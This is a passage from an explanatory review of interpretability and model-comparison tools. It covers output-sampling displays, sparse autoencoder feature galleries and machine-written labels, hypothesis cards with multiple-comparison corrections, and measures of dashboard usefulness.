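A reader can judge two answers correctly and still be wrong about the models that produced them. A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Suppose two models both add a safety warning to half of their answers. A single pair has a 50% chance of showing a warning on one side only, and a reader could easily conclude that one model adds warnings more often.

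Readers who see only a few answers will probably miss a rare fault. If a model makes a certain mistake in 2% of its answers, the chance of seeing it at least once is 2% with one answer, 18% with ten and 64% with fifty. One participant in Gero and colleagues' case studies found that a prompt failed once in 50 runs. The failure mattered because a wrong output would break the web application she planned to use the prompt in.

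A single answer can also make a model look more inventive than it is. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked a model to make up a historical figure, and most of the results were named "Elara". Someone who read only one biography could not notice the repetition. The 13 researchers they interviewed already knew that single outputs mislead and often sampled five to ten, but they found long lists of text overwhelming.

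### Displays of many outputs

Gero and colleagues tested their aids on 24 graduate students. Each student had up to ten minutes to list differences between 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4, both now several generations old. Students listed more differences with the grid and highlighting than with plain lists. They also worked longer, 9.7 minutes against 8.8, which may explain some of the gain. The study counted every difference students listed, whether or not it was correct. When students had to choose and edit one of nine versions of an email, the aids had no measurable effect, probably because nine emails are quick to read.

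The students found the colored groups of matching sentences most useful. But the highlighting depends on repetition, and it marked nothing in one participant's collection of stories and poems because the texts had too little in common.

Other tools summarize the outputs instead of showing all the text. *Evalet* (2025) splits answers into fragments and maps what the fragments do, with a separate map for each criterion. In *Exposing the Unsaid*, Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) look for bias by changing one word in a prompt, such as replacing "She" in "She decided to work as" with a series of men's names. They merge hundreds of completions into two side-by-side trees, one for each group.

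To keep the trees readable, the tool leaves out rare sentence patterns, so a word can be missing from one tree even though the model sometimes produces it in that context. The tool can calculate how probable a word from one tree would have been in the other context, so that readers don't wrongly conclude the model never produces it there. Pelossi and colleagues report that a preliminary user study found less mental effort and better support for detecting bias. They designed the tool for language researchers, prompt engineers and advanced users.

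Reif and colleagues' tool, GROVE, merges all the answers to a prompt into one graph. Each answer starts as a chain of words. The software merges words from different chains if their similarity in meaning, minus 0.05 for each position between them, exceeds a threshold. At the default threshold of 0.5, even identical words stay separate if they are ten or more positions apart. Every answer remains visible as a continuous path, and common phrases appear as thick bundles of paths.

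Three experiments compared this graph with a plain list. Crowd workers played the role of game designers and examined short descriptions of monsters and places. The analysis included only people who completed the task with both displays.

| Task | People analyzed | More accurate display | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which of two sets is more varied | 36 of 47 | Graph | 12 points |
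| Answer questions about one set of 20 outputs | 26 of 44 | List | 6 points |
| Identify differences between two prompts, with 20 outputs each | 40 of 40 | List | 10 points |

All three differences were statistically significant. For the first result, the researchers counted the set produced at a higher "temperature", a setting that makes word choice more random, as the more varied one and therefore the right answer. But the temperatures differed by only 0.1, so in some pairs that set may not have been more varied. In the second experiment, the analysis excluded 18 of the 44 participants, which makes the small advantage for lists less certain.

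The results suggest using a graph to judge variety and a list to check details. About 80% of participants liked the idea of combining the two, but the experiments didn't test this. Graphs become unreadable when answers are long and very different, as with the answers to a prompt asking for a story about Seattle.

### Evidence from lay readers

The third GROVE experiment comes closest to testing whether lay readers can learn about a model by comparing texts. Participants answered questions that had right answers, such as which of two hidden prompts had probably produced a given sentence. They did better with plain text than with the more elaborate display. However, the two sets of text came from different prompts, not different models.

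It is less clear whether seeing several answers leads people to trust a model appropriately. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) had 19 people at a university each read a single answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and two sets of ten answers to the same question. One of the sets had similar sentences highlighted. Neither the number of answers nor the highlighting had a statistically significant effect on trust, workload or how humanlike the model seemed. The study was small, and most participants were in computer science. Reif and colleagues cite it as showing that a single answer fosters undue trust, which is more than the results support.

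In the interviews, several participants treated agreement among the answers as a sign of accuracy. One said that if the main answer stayed the same, "I wouldn't even check Google." Such agreement can mislead readers, as it could with a logic puzzle in the same study about which of three girls has an elder brother. The correct answer is Clarissa, the youngest in her family, but eight of the ten answers on one screen began by naming Keira, the oldest in hers. Current models are much better at logic, but repeated answers from any model can share the same mistake.

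Many people compare chatbots side by side on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. One public dataset from the site contains 33,000 votes. These votes show which answers people preferred but don't measure what they learned about either model. A better test of learning would be to show readers several answers from two models and then ask them which model wrote a new one, but nobody seems to have tried this with lay readers.

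## How reliable are sorted galleries of examples?

A sorted gallery can help people understand a model's internals by showing the texts or images that activate one feature most, strongest first. For a language model, software runs a large collection of texts through the model and records how strongly the feature activates on each token. It then sorts the passages by their highest activation and displays the top ones with the active tokens colored. Galleries for image models rank whole images or small patches in the same way.

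Readers need galleries because a sparse autoencoder's features have no names. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, built galleries for a network that recognizes aircraft. Sharma divided each photo into 49 patches and saved the 50 patches that activated each feature most. One gallery mostly showed rear landing gear, but it also contained engine parts, and every patch came from a Boeing 737. "Landing gear" would be a natural label for this feature, but it would omit the engine parts and the aircraft model. Of the 8,192 features, Sharma inspected only the 100 with the strongest galleries, so the rest may be harder to interpret.

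A guess about what a feature responds to, based on its top examples, can be wrong because the feature may also activate on things the gallery doesn't show, or may stay inactive on things that match the guess.

### A feature page on Neuronpedia

Every feature on Neuronpedia has its own page. A typical page, for feature 28590 in layer 18 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, shows the label "references to coffee and its cultural significance" and the model that wrote it, GPT-4o mini.

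Two lists show which tokens the feature makes the model more or less likely to produce. They are titled positive and negative logits, after the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. "Coffee" is first on the positive list at 0.27 and "tea" is second at 0.25, but the feature's label omits tea. The negative list has no obvious theme and includes "Caesar", "pumping" and "Prairie".

The page also gives the feature's density, the share of tokens on which it is active, as 0.034%. The examples come from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, so the feature would be active on roughly 1,070 of them. Someone who reads the top 20 examples therefore sees less than 2% of the places where the feature is active.

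Visitors can switch between snippets and full passages, steer the model with the feature, comment, and save features to lists. They can also vote on labels, request a new one or write their own. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, the site's guide, acknowledges that these pages "can seem a little overwhelming at first". The most useful part for a non-expert is probably the box for testing custom text, which requires no knowledge of logits or densities. A visitor who doubts the coffee label can type a sentence about tea and see which words activate the feature.

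### Who writes the labels?

Language models write most labels because there are too many features for people to read. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that labeling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. It also found that the model's explanations were similar to those written by people. This similarity does not guarantee that the explanations are accurate, since a person who reads only the top examples can draw the same wrong conclusion as a model.

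Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* method gives the labeling model 24 tokens of text around each of the strongest activations and prompts it for a concise explanation. A variant, *np_max-act-logits*, adds the ten tokens with the highest logits. Neither method's listed settings include weak activations or texts on which the feature stays inactive, so the label is based on the same incomplete evidence that the top of the gallery shows.

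Two methods can also produce very different labels for the same feature. On one Neuronpedia page, the first label is "the" and the second describes Christian doctrinal terms such as "Scripture" and "God". On another, one label is "objective reporting" and the other describes Latin-derived word endings in Portuguese. On a third, both labels concern JSON, a data format. Three pages are too few to establish how often labels conflict, but a reader who saw only one label from either conflicting pair would have had no reason to doubt it.

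Some pages score a label out of 100 on how well it predicts activations, while others, such as one for a programming feature on Neuronpedia, are marked "No Scores". Neuronpedia's *fall update* of November 2025 announced updated labels for many features of Google's Gemma 2 models, written with a method designed for newer reasoning models.

Bad labels also affect search, because tools often find features by their labels. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an explorer that retrieves features whose Neuronpedia labels resemble a word the user enters. A search for "fox" consistently returned features about Fox News. Yan and colleagues call their reliance on machine-written labels a key limitation.

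### How Monitor ranks neurons

Monitor, an interface from the research lab Transluce, ranks neurons for a given text, whereas a gallery ranks texts for a given neuron. It can rank the neurons by how strongly they are active or by an estimate of how much they contributed to a particular word in the model's reply. The two rankings can differ because a neuron can be very active without having much influence on that word.

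Users see a short description of each neuron, written by a small language model that Choi, Huang and colleagues trained to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, 2024). On automated measures, its descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, a talk on Transluce's tools, Steinhardt reports using Monitor to investigate why models often said that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11, a well-known mistake of models from that time.

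An error in a description is harder to notice in a list of descriptions than in a gallery, because the user doesn't read the examples behind it. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced that it had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, so reading such lists is no longer limited to one lab's tool.

### Why the top of the list misleads

Suppose a feature is labeled "legal contracts". A reader divides its activations into three bands by strength, picks ten random examples from each, and counts how many fit the label. The numbers here are invented.

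| Band | Share of activations | Examples that fit | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 1% | 10 of 10 | 1.0% |
| Middle | 19% | 4 of 10 | 7.6% |
| Weakest | 80% | 1 of 10 | 8.0% |
| All | 100% | | 16.6% |

An ordinary gallery would show only the strongest band, where the label looks perfect, but the label fits about 17% of all activations. To get this figure, the reader has to weight each band by its share of activations. Pooling the 30 examples without weighting them would give 15 out of 30, or 50%, which is about three times too high.

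However, ten examples are too few for the weakest band. With one fit in ten, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Even if the figures for the other two bands were exact, the overall rate could be anywhere from 9% to 44%. If the reader checked 100 examples from the weakest band and ten fitted, the range for the overall rate would shrink to between 13% and 23%. Readers therefore need the most examples from the weakest band, which galleries normally leave out.

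In the 17% figure, every activation counts equally. Stronger activations add more of the feature's direction to the model's internal state, so someone interested in the feature's effect on the model might weight activations by strength. If the average strengths in the three bands were 10, 3 and 1, the label would fit 28% of the weighted total, which is still far below what the top of the list suggests.

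Weak activations are sometimes noise, but they can also come from a second concept that the neuron responds to. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a method for explaining neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts. One language model generates broad explanations from the strongest examples, and others split these into parts and group the parts by meaning. The system then repeatedly checks each explanation against the neuron's measured activations and revises it.

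For some neurons, even examples from the full range of positive values don't show everything the neuron does. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) is a tool for researchers who study a type of neuron common in recent language models. Two values determine this neuron's activation, and each can be positive or negative. The four combinations of signs sometimes have quite different functions, which a list sorted from the highest activation down can fail to show.

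### Sampling every band and adding near-misses

Some galleries already include weaker examples. One from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, shows the limits of each activation band and the share of activations it contains, such as 28.9% or 23.1%. Readers can use these shares to weight the bands themselves.

The Stanford NLP Group has published a gallery that shows the top activations first, then samples from lower intervals. Its label is "conditional phrases indicating duration or continuity", but the top examples include "What is HTTP?" and a question about Asian capitals, neither of which contains a conditional phrase. A label can therefore also be wrong for examples at the top of a list.

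Sampling from every band still leaves out examples on which the feature is inactive. Suppose all the top images for a feature show red cars. The feature could stand for red things, cars, or only red cars, and more pictures of red cars won't settle which. Near-misses, which share only some properties with the top images, can distinguish these possibilities. For example, if the feature activates on a red bicycle but not on a blue car, it probably responds to red.

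To compute *eleuther_fuzz*, an automated score on Neuronpedia, a language model reads a label and some passages with highlighted tokens, and judges whether those tokens should activate the feature. Some passages come from different parts of the feature's activation range, and others are inactive. The highlighted tokens in the inactive passages are random, so they seldom come close to fitting the label and are easy to reject. A label that is right about common cases but wrong about rare ones can therefore still score well.

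Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and graded the kinds of evidence for a feature's description. They consider the evidence for a label weak if it consists only of selected activating examples. The evidence is moderate if the label predicts which new texts activate the feature and which don't. It is stronger if the label also holds for near-misses and counterexamples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. By this standard, an ordinary gallery provides only weak evidence for its label.

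### The coffee feature that activates on coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested labeled features in Llama-3.1-8B. A layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" matched its label. It activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and it activated more strongly when test sentences were more closely related to coffee.

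A feature in layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee", but it responded to the token "coff", so it activated on "coffin" as well as "coffee". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Most words that begin with "coff" in ordinary text are probably about coffee, which would explain why the labeling model got it wrong.

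Two more features, in layers 6 and 19, had the same label, but all three activated differently on a text about coffee. Layer 18 alone had five features with labels related to coffee or cafés. For each label, the researchers chose ten terms that should fit it especially well and measured how strongly all five features responded. For only two of the five lists, the matching feature had the strongest response. Feature 28590, whose Neuronpedia page appears above, came fourth out of five on its own list.

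Other labels were less accurate. A feature labeled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" activated on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" by itself. Another, whose label mentions climate change, was active on about 97% of all tokens.

Ronge and colleagues chose these examples to probe for weaknesses, so the study doesn't measure how common such failures are. They also found features that matched abstract labels, including one for regret and mourning. A feature with a bad label can still be useful. The researchers see features for strings of letters as evidence against the method, which aims to find human concepts. For a dashboard user, though, the label "words that begin with coff" would have been accurate and harmless.

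### When a feature misses what it should detect

The coffin example concerns a feature that activates too widely. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) studies features that activate too narrowly. It defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that the feature activates on texts similar to those known to activate it.

The researchers collected 15 activating examples for each feature, mostly from the top of the list, and cut them to a few words on either side of the active token. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, used these examples to write ten similar texts. The researchers defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of these texts that activated it. In early trials, adding machine-written labels to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were too general, so the researchers left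 them out.

They sampled 10,000 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024, and tested only the 2,061 that appeared often enough and still activated reliably on the shortened examples. Most of these had high sensitivity. But among 1,347 features that an automated measure rated as easy to interpret, 82 (about 6%) activated on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth.

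Each feature was tested on only ten texts, so some of the 82 could have scored low by bad luck. A feature that detects 70% of similar texts has about a 15% chance of activating on five or fewer out of ten, but only about a 0.2% chance of activating on two or fewer, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the 23.

The new texts might also have been poor imitations, so annotators rated 102 texts without knowing where each came from. They called 79% of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. The features therefore missed texts that they should have detected. One of the authors was among the annotators, so these ratings don't measure how well lay readers understand a gallery.

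Average sensitivity fell as the number of features grew, from 0.92 to 0.94 for sparse autoencoders with about 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. One known cause is that a specific feature can activate instead of a general one. For example, a passage about algebra may activate an algebra feature but not a mathematics feature. The averages cover only features that passed the researchers' checks, which excluded 51% at the smaller size and 79% at the larger. Sensitivity may differ for rare features and those that depend on longer passages.

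When a feature has low sensitivity, its inactivity is hard for a dashboard user to interpret. For example, a conversation may contain a harmful request even if a feature labeled "harmful requests" is inactive throughout.

### Can people predict what activates a unit?

Experiments with image galleries test more directly what people learn from them. Participants see images that activate one unit of a network strongly and, usually, others that activate it weakly. They then decide which of two new images activates it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

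Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used this task to compare two kinds of gallery for an image network called Inception V1. One contained photographs, and the other contained synthetic images that software had generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible. The ten participants in the first experiment were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any gallery, they did little better than chance.

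A second experiment with 23 participants compared lay people with experts, defined as people familiar with this kind of network or with synthetic images of this type. The two groups did about equally well, although a study this small could have missed a moderate difference. Accuracy depended on the number of examples, and was 73% when participants had a single photograph as a guide.

The 92% is close to a best case. Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure the most that people could learn from a gallery, so they chose the two test images from the extremes of each unit's activation range. A participant who had learned only what the images that activate the unit most strongly looked like could still do well.

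Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the test with more than 1,900 crowd workers. They selected workers for experience and reliability on the crowdsourcing platform, not for knowledge of machine learning, so most were presumably lay people. Each worker completed 40 rounds after at least five practice rounds with feedback. The study collected over 130,000 answers on 767 units from nine image models.

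With photographs, workers were right about 80% of the time for every model. That is the accuracy expected if they knew the answer in about 60% of cases and guessed at random in the rest, getting half of those right. Larger models and more training data didn't make the units easier to predict. Workers did slightly worse on the newest models in the study than on GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), which was almost a decade old.

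The researchers again started with test images from the extremes. When they replaced these with images that caused less extreme activations, they reported that performance "breaks down dramatically". Similarly, in the invented example of the contract feature, reading only the strongest band taught the reader little about the other 99% of activations. Galleries of photographs evidently help lay people recognize the images that activate a unit most strongly, but help much less with the ordinary cases that make up most of what the unit responds to.

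Zimmermann and colleagues published the answers so that others could develop automated measures of how interpretable a unit is. Much of the later work on text features, including the sensitivity study and Neuronpedia's scores, has used language models instead of human participants. This makes it possible to test thousands of features, but Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment in which features from models with random weights, which had learned nothing, did about as well on automated scoring in several settings as features from trained models. Direct evidence about lay readers is still limited to pictures and to image models from 2023 or earlier.

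## How can users record a hypothesis and hand it on for testing?

People who compare answers or browse a gallery often form a guess about a model, such as "model B refuses more medical questions". A hypothesis card saves the claim, the versions of the model and data, examples for and against, a test, its result and the current status, so that someone else can check the guess. Users can export the card in a format colleagues can open.

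A completed card might look like this. The figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model B refuses a larger share of medical questions than model A |
| Models | Exact version of each, with identical instructions and settings |
| Origin | Browsing 40 topics with 40 questions each, of which medicine was one |
| Examples for | B alone refused 6 medical questions, including one about the maximum dose of ibuprofen |
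| Examples against | Both models answered the other 34, including one about alcohol and sleeping pills |
| Test | Put 300 new medical questions to both models, and have someone who can't see the models' names mark the refusals |
| Threshold | 5%, set before the test |
| Result | B alone refused 19, A alone refused 5, both refused 6, neither refused 270 |
| Status | Supported |

The models behaved differently on 24 of the 300 new questions, with a split of 19 to 5. As with the chess answers earlier, the user can calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, if there is no real difference. Here it is 2 × 55,455/2²⁴, or about 0.7%. This is below the threshold, so the status is "supported".

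The claim covers only medical questions, and B might refuse more questions on every subject. To find out, the user would need a second card that compares the gap on medical questions with the gap on other questions. The examples against the claim also matter, because a colleague who saw only the six refusals might think that B refuses most medical questions. The philosophy student who had an idea about gender stereotypes from one prompt could have filled in the top of such a card, but not the test.

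### The same idea under other names

These records have no standard name. In CrossCheck, the histogram tool, they are called notes. *Designing for Friction* (2026) describes a canvas on which users arrange pictures and their machine-written captions as cards, then add sticky notes with observations and hypotheses. Engineers usually write up their findings as a report, such as a checklist or a model card, according to *fAIlureNotes* (2023), a paper about a tool that helps designers find a model's weaknesses. A model card is a short document about a whole model's performance, risks and intended uses, whereas a hypothesis card covers one claim.

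*EVis+* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a geoscience tool that comes close to the full pattern. The tool turns published findings into hypotheses and charts for testing them. Each chart comes with a question that states what would confirm or contradict the hypothesis. Users save discoveries as note cards containing the selected data, the charts, their comments and summary statistics. Clicking a card restores the selection, and users can export the card with the hypothesis and the published findings behind it.

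In one case study, a geoscientist explored 26,304 sensor records to find out why rocks crack. The initial hypothesis was that cracks form when a sun-warmed face of a rock is hotter than the opposite face. The charts showed a stronger pattern when the bottom of the rock was hotter than the top, and further exploration led to a new hypothesis about moisture. More charts from the same records seemed to support it. However, the hypothesis came from those records, so an independent test would need new ones.

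A card can also contain real evidence for a claim that goes beyond it. Yang and colleagues' software generated the claim that carbon dioxide levels above 10% slow the growth of algae, but the cited study had tested only 10%. An automatic check that the quotation was real could not catch this error, but a reader caught it by comparing the claim with the source.

### HypoML: conclusions first, statistics on request

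*HypoML* (Wang, Alexander and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for testing whether extra information about a concept would help a model. In the main example, a small image network recognizes clothes in pictures rotated at random. The developers train it twice, once with an upright copy beside each rotated picture and once with random noise in place of the copy. They then test both versions with and without upright copies, which gives four sets of results.

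The four sets form six pairs, and the software compares each pair with a t-test, a standard check of whether a difference between averages is larger than chance would usually produce. It uses the results to judge 12 built-in hypotheses, such as "the extra information is useful". For instance, if the version with upright copies beats the version without them, "useful" gains a point, while "harmful" and "the ordinary model has already learned this" each lose one. A hypothesis with a positive total counts as confirmed, one with a negative total as rejected, and one with zero as unproven.

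Wang and colleagues first drew this reasoning in the order the software performs it, from data to tests to hypotheses. The lines between tests and hypotheses became tangled, and most of the potential users they consulted wanted to see the conclusions immediately. The final design therefore puts the conclusions first and lets users trace each one back to the tests and accuracy scores. It shows a p-value as a shaded area under a bell curve. An earlier version used a circle that grew as the p-value shrank, which people in an informal pilot found "confusing".

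The upright copies were useful, but the version trained with them did worse than the ordinary one when the copies were missing. When the extra information was a picture's average brightness, most hypotheses remained unproven. A hypothesis card also needs "unproven" as a third status. If B had refused only slightly more of the 300 questions than A, that would have been the right entry, because a small difference might still exist.

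Users can change the p-value threshold and see how the conclusions change. This helps them explore, but it also lets them pick a threshold that gives the answer they want, so the card above records a threshold chosen beforehand. The point totals also need some caution because each set of results appears in three of the six comparisons, so the points are not independent evidence. Wang and colleagues designed the tool mainly for model developers and did not report a formal user study.

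### Where the hypotheses come from

Most hypotheses start with a person noticing something. *What Did My AI Learn?* (Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes turning such scattered observations into an explanation as sensemaking. Cabrera and colleagues used a framework of how data scientists do this to design AIFinnity, a tool for models that handle both images and text. Ten data scientists thought aloud while using it to choose an image-captioning model. They found that the tool's workflow matched the participants' thinking and helped them discover and validate model behaviors. This is encouraging, but all ten participants were specialists, so the result may not hold for non-experts.

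In *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, a later experiment by Mohammadzadeh, Françoise and colleagues (2026), 60 non-experts looked for gender bias in an image-captioning model. Each person used a basic interface, one that let them mask parts of a picture, or one that let them filter the captions. People who masked pictures tested in detail which visual cues mattered, while those who filtered captions found broader differences in how the model described men and women. The interface therefore influenced which hypotheses people formed, so a card should name the interface used.

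Software can also propose hypotheses. The method in Movva, Peng and colleagues' *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025) starts with texts that each have a known outcome, such as headlines and their click rates:

1. A sparse autoencoder learns features from embeddings of the texts.
2. A regression picks the features that best predict the outcome. It penalizes the use of many features, so most drop out.
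3. A language model reads ten texts that activate a chosen feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes the difference. It does this several times, and the software keeps the description that best separates further examples.

One resulting hypothesis was that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more clicks. Another was that headlines with a question for the reader get fewer.

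The third step can go wrong because, as the coffee and coffin example showed, a description may not match its feature. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on the damage for outcomes between 0 and 1. Let S be the gap in the average outcome between texts that activate the feature and texts that don't. The gap between texts that fit the description and texts that don't is then at least S − e, where

e = (1 − m)/q

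Here m is the share of matching texts that activate the feature or the share of activating texts that match, whichever is smaller. q is the share of texts that don't match or the share of texts that don't activate the feature, whichever is smaller.

Suppose the outcome is whether model B refuses a question, and B refuses 20 percentage points more often when a certain feature is active. The feature is active on 5% of questions, and 5% match its description, so q is 0.95. If m is 90%, e is about 0.105, and B is guaranteed to refuse questions that match the description at least 9 points more often than those that don't. If m is 80%, e rises to 0.21 and no gap is guaranteed. The description might still predict refusals, but the user would have to test that directly.

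Movva and colleagues tested the descriptions on texts they had not used in the first two steps. Across headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, 45 of 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. If all 60 hypotheses were false, testing them at the 5% level would give three significant results on average, so chance cannot explain the 45.

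A hypothesis can pass such a test and still be misleading. For example, medical questions might be longer than others, and B might refuse long questions on any subject. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method so that researchers can name such factors in advance and account for them when selecting features.

In the Grok-4 comparison, Jiang and colleagues used a judge model to check for each difference in the same answers that had suggested it. This is a weaker check because it cannot rule out a chance pattern in those answers. The differences reported for Grok-4 are too large to be chance, but smaller ones would need to be tested on new prompts.

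### Why browsing produces false findings

At the 5% level, a test of a false hypothesis has a one in twenty chance of coming out positive. Testing forty false hypotheses therefore gives two false positives on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

A dashboard user who scans forty topics for unusual refusal rates makes forty comparisons, usually without noticing, even if they record only the most striking one on a card. Pu and Kay (2018), in *The garden of forking paths in visualization*, recall the statistician John Tukey's warning that it is "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmed.

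*Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) measured how often people report patterns that aren't real. Participants explored datasets that the researchers had generated, so the researchers knew which patterns were real. The researchers asked participants for "any reliable observations" and turned each one into a statement they could check, such as "the average age is 50". More than 60% of the reported insights were false.

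That figure probably overstates the problem for more focused work. In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) contrast it with a study by Battle and Heer, whose participants answered set questions with the charting program Tableau and got at most 25% wrong. The two figures measure different things, since the first is the share of volunteered claims that were false and the second is the share of all answers that were wrong. Battle and Heer also thought their participants might have been more used to working with data. Sarma and colleagues add that participants in the 2018 study saw no display of uncertainty and had no incentive to be careful, so they may have tried to report as many insights as possible.

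Their own experiment had both. They asked 180 crowd workers to decide which sales regions of a company were profitable, based on 20 of the 200 stores in each region. Participants saw 12, 16 or 20 graphs at a time. They won 50 points for correctly marking a region as profitable and lost 150 for marking an unprofitable one as profitable. One group saw only a dot for each store. The other groups saw the uncertainty of the average, either as an interval or as a curve.

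People who saw intervals or curves made fewer false positives than an uncorrected statistical test, while those who saw only dots made more. This is good evidence for showing uncertainty to a general audience, but showing it was not enough by itself. In all three groups, more than a quarter of the regions people marked as profitable were not, which was above the rate the scoring system was meant to encourage. People also didn't become noticeably stricter when there were more graphs.

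### Corrections and new data

A correction for multiple tests requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For forty topics, a 5% threshold becomes 0.125%, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and aims to limit the share of false positives among the findings a user keeps. The user ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with 5% × k/40. The user then keeps the finding with the last p-value that is within its limit, along with every finding ranked before it.

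Suppose the browsing behind the medical card had produced these results, with p-values above 5% for the other 35 topics:

| Topic | Only B refused | Only A refused | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 12 | 0 | 0.05% | 0.125% |
| Drugs | 10 | 0 | 0.20% | 0.250% |
| Hacking | 12 | 1 | 0.34% | 0.375% |
| Gambling | 9 | 0 | 0.39% | 0.500% |
| Medicine | 6 | 0 | 3.1% | 0.625% |

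Without a correction, all five topics would count as findings. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the first four, and Bonferroni keeps only weapons. Both corrections exclude medicine, although the later test found a real difference there. Corrections prevent false findings but also exclude some true ones.

The alternative is to test the claim on held-out data, which the user sets aside before browsing and doesn't look at until the claim is fixed. Movva and colleagues reserved about 4,400 pairs of headlines for this. With a chatbot, the user can often write new questions instead, as on the medical card. The user then needn't correct for the forty original comparisons, because the new questions played no part in choosing the claim. If the user tested all five topics on new data, the Bonferroni threshold for five tests would be 1%, and the medical result of 0.7% would still pass.

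Held-out data can test a claim only once, because a user who rewords the claim after seeing the result and retries it on the same questions is exploring again. Splitting a small dataset also leaves less evidence for both exploring and testing. Zgraggen and colleagues found that correcting for multiple comparisons could work about as well as using a separate dataset, but the correction had to include every comparison, even those that led to no insight. Few people could remember them all, so the dashboard would have to log what they looked at. At the least, a card should record roughly how many comparisons came before the claim.

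### Interactive model cards

The most detailed study of documents meant for people outside machine learning is *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), in which Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed 30 people about a model that labels sentences as positive or negative. The first ten were experts in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, who thought aloud while looking at an ordinary model card, a mock-up of an interactive card, and a report on the model's performance for different groups of examples. All ten doubted that a non-expert analyst would understand the ordinary card or know what to do with it.

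The researchers used this feedback to build a working version. Users could enter their own sentences, dispute the model's predictions, upload data and define groups of examples to check. A warning appeared when a group was too small. One expert had thought the model did well on a group before noticing how few examples it contained.

Twenty analysts then spent an hour each on the ordinary card and, after a demonstration, the interactive one. They were non-experts only in the sense that the researchers had excluded people with university training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. Eleven of the 20 rated their skills in machine learning or data science as advanced or expert, and one had the job title of machine learning researcher.

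Crisan and colleagues grouped the comments into themes, including design, guidance, trust and safety, and what they call productive skepticism, an attitude that is neither too trusting nor too dismissive. Three results are relevant to hypothesis cards:

- Almost half of the analysts could not work out from the ordinary card what the model did. A card for a single claim should therefore begin with a plain description of the model.
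- Eighteen found the interactive card easier to read and understand, and 15 mentioned the ability to add examples as a help. Four felt overloaded.
- Ethical warnings had little effect. One analyst took "bias" to be a technical term with nothing to do with discrimination.

The study's design favored the interactive card because everyone saw it second and with a demonstration. The interactive card also had clearer wording and layout, so the study can't show how much the interactivity contributed.

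Eighteen of the 20 analysts brought up sharing the card with colleagues or clients without being asked. One said sharing it could help with communication problems between the team's data expert and the rest of the business. But none of them handed a card to anyone. Yang and colleagues ran their evaluation with eight researchers, two of them co-authors, and did not test the note cards or their export separately. Nobody appears to have measured whether a person who receives an exported card can understand the claim, repeat the test and get the same result. A good experiment would include some cards with deliberate flaws, such as a claim tested on the data that suggested it, to see whether recipients notice.

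## How is a dashboard's usefulness measured?

A dashboard can be popular and pleasant to use and still leave people with wrong ideas about a model. Researchers measure usefulness in at least eight ways, which the table orders roughly from weakest to strongest evidence of benefit.

| Measure | What researchers record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | How many people use the tool, and how often | People find it worth their time | Whether they draw correct conclusions |
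| Satisfaction | Ratings of liking, trust or helpfulness | People are willing to use it | Whether it helps them |
| Usability | Ratings of how easy the tool is to operate | Whether the interface gets in the way | Whether people understand what it shows |
| Self-rated understanding | Agreement with statements such as "I understand the score" | Which parts people find confusing | Whether they are right about the rest |
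| Comprehension test | Answers to questions with right answers | What people know about the model | Whether they can use that knowledge |
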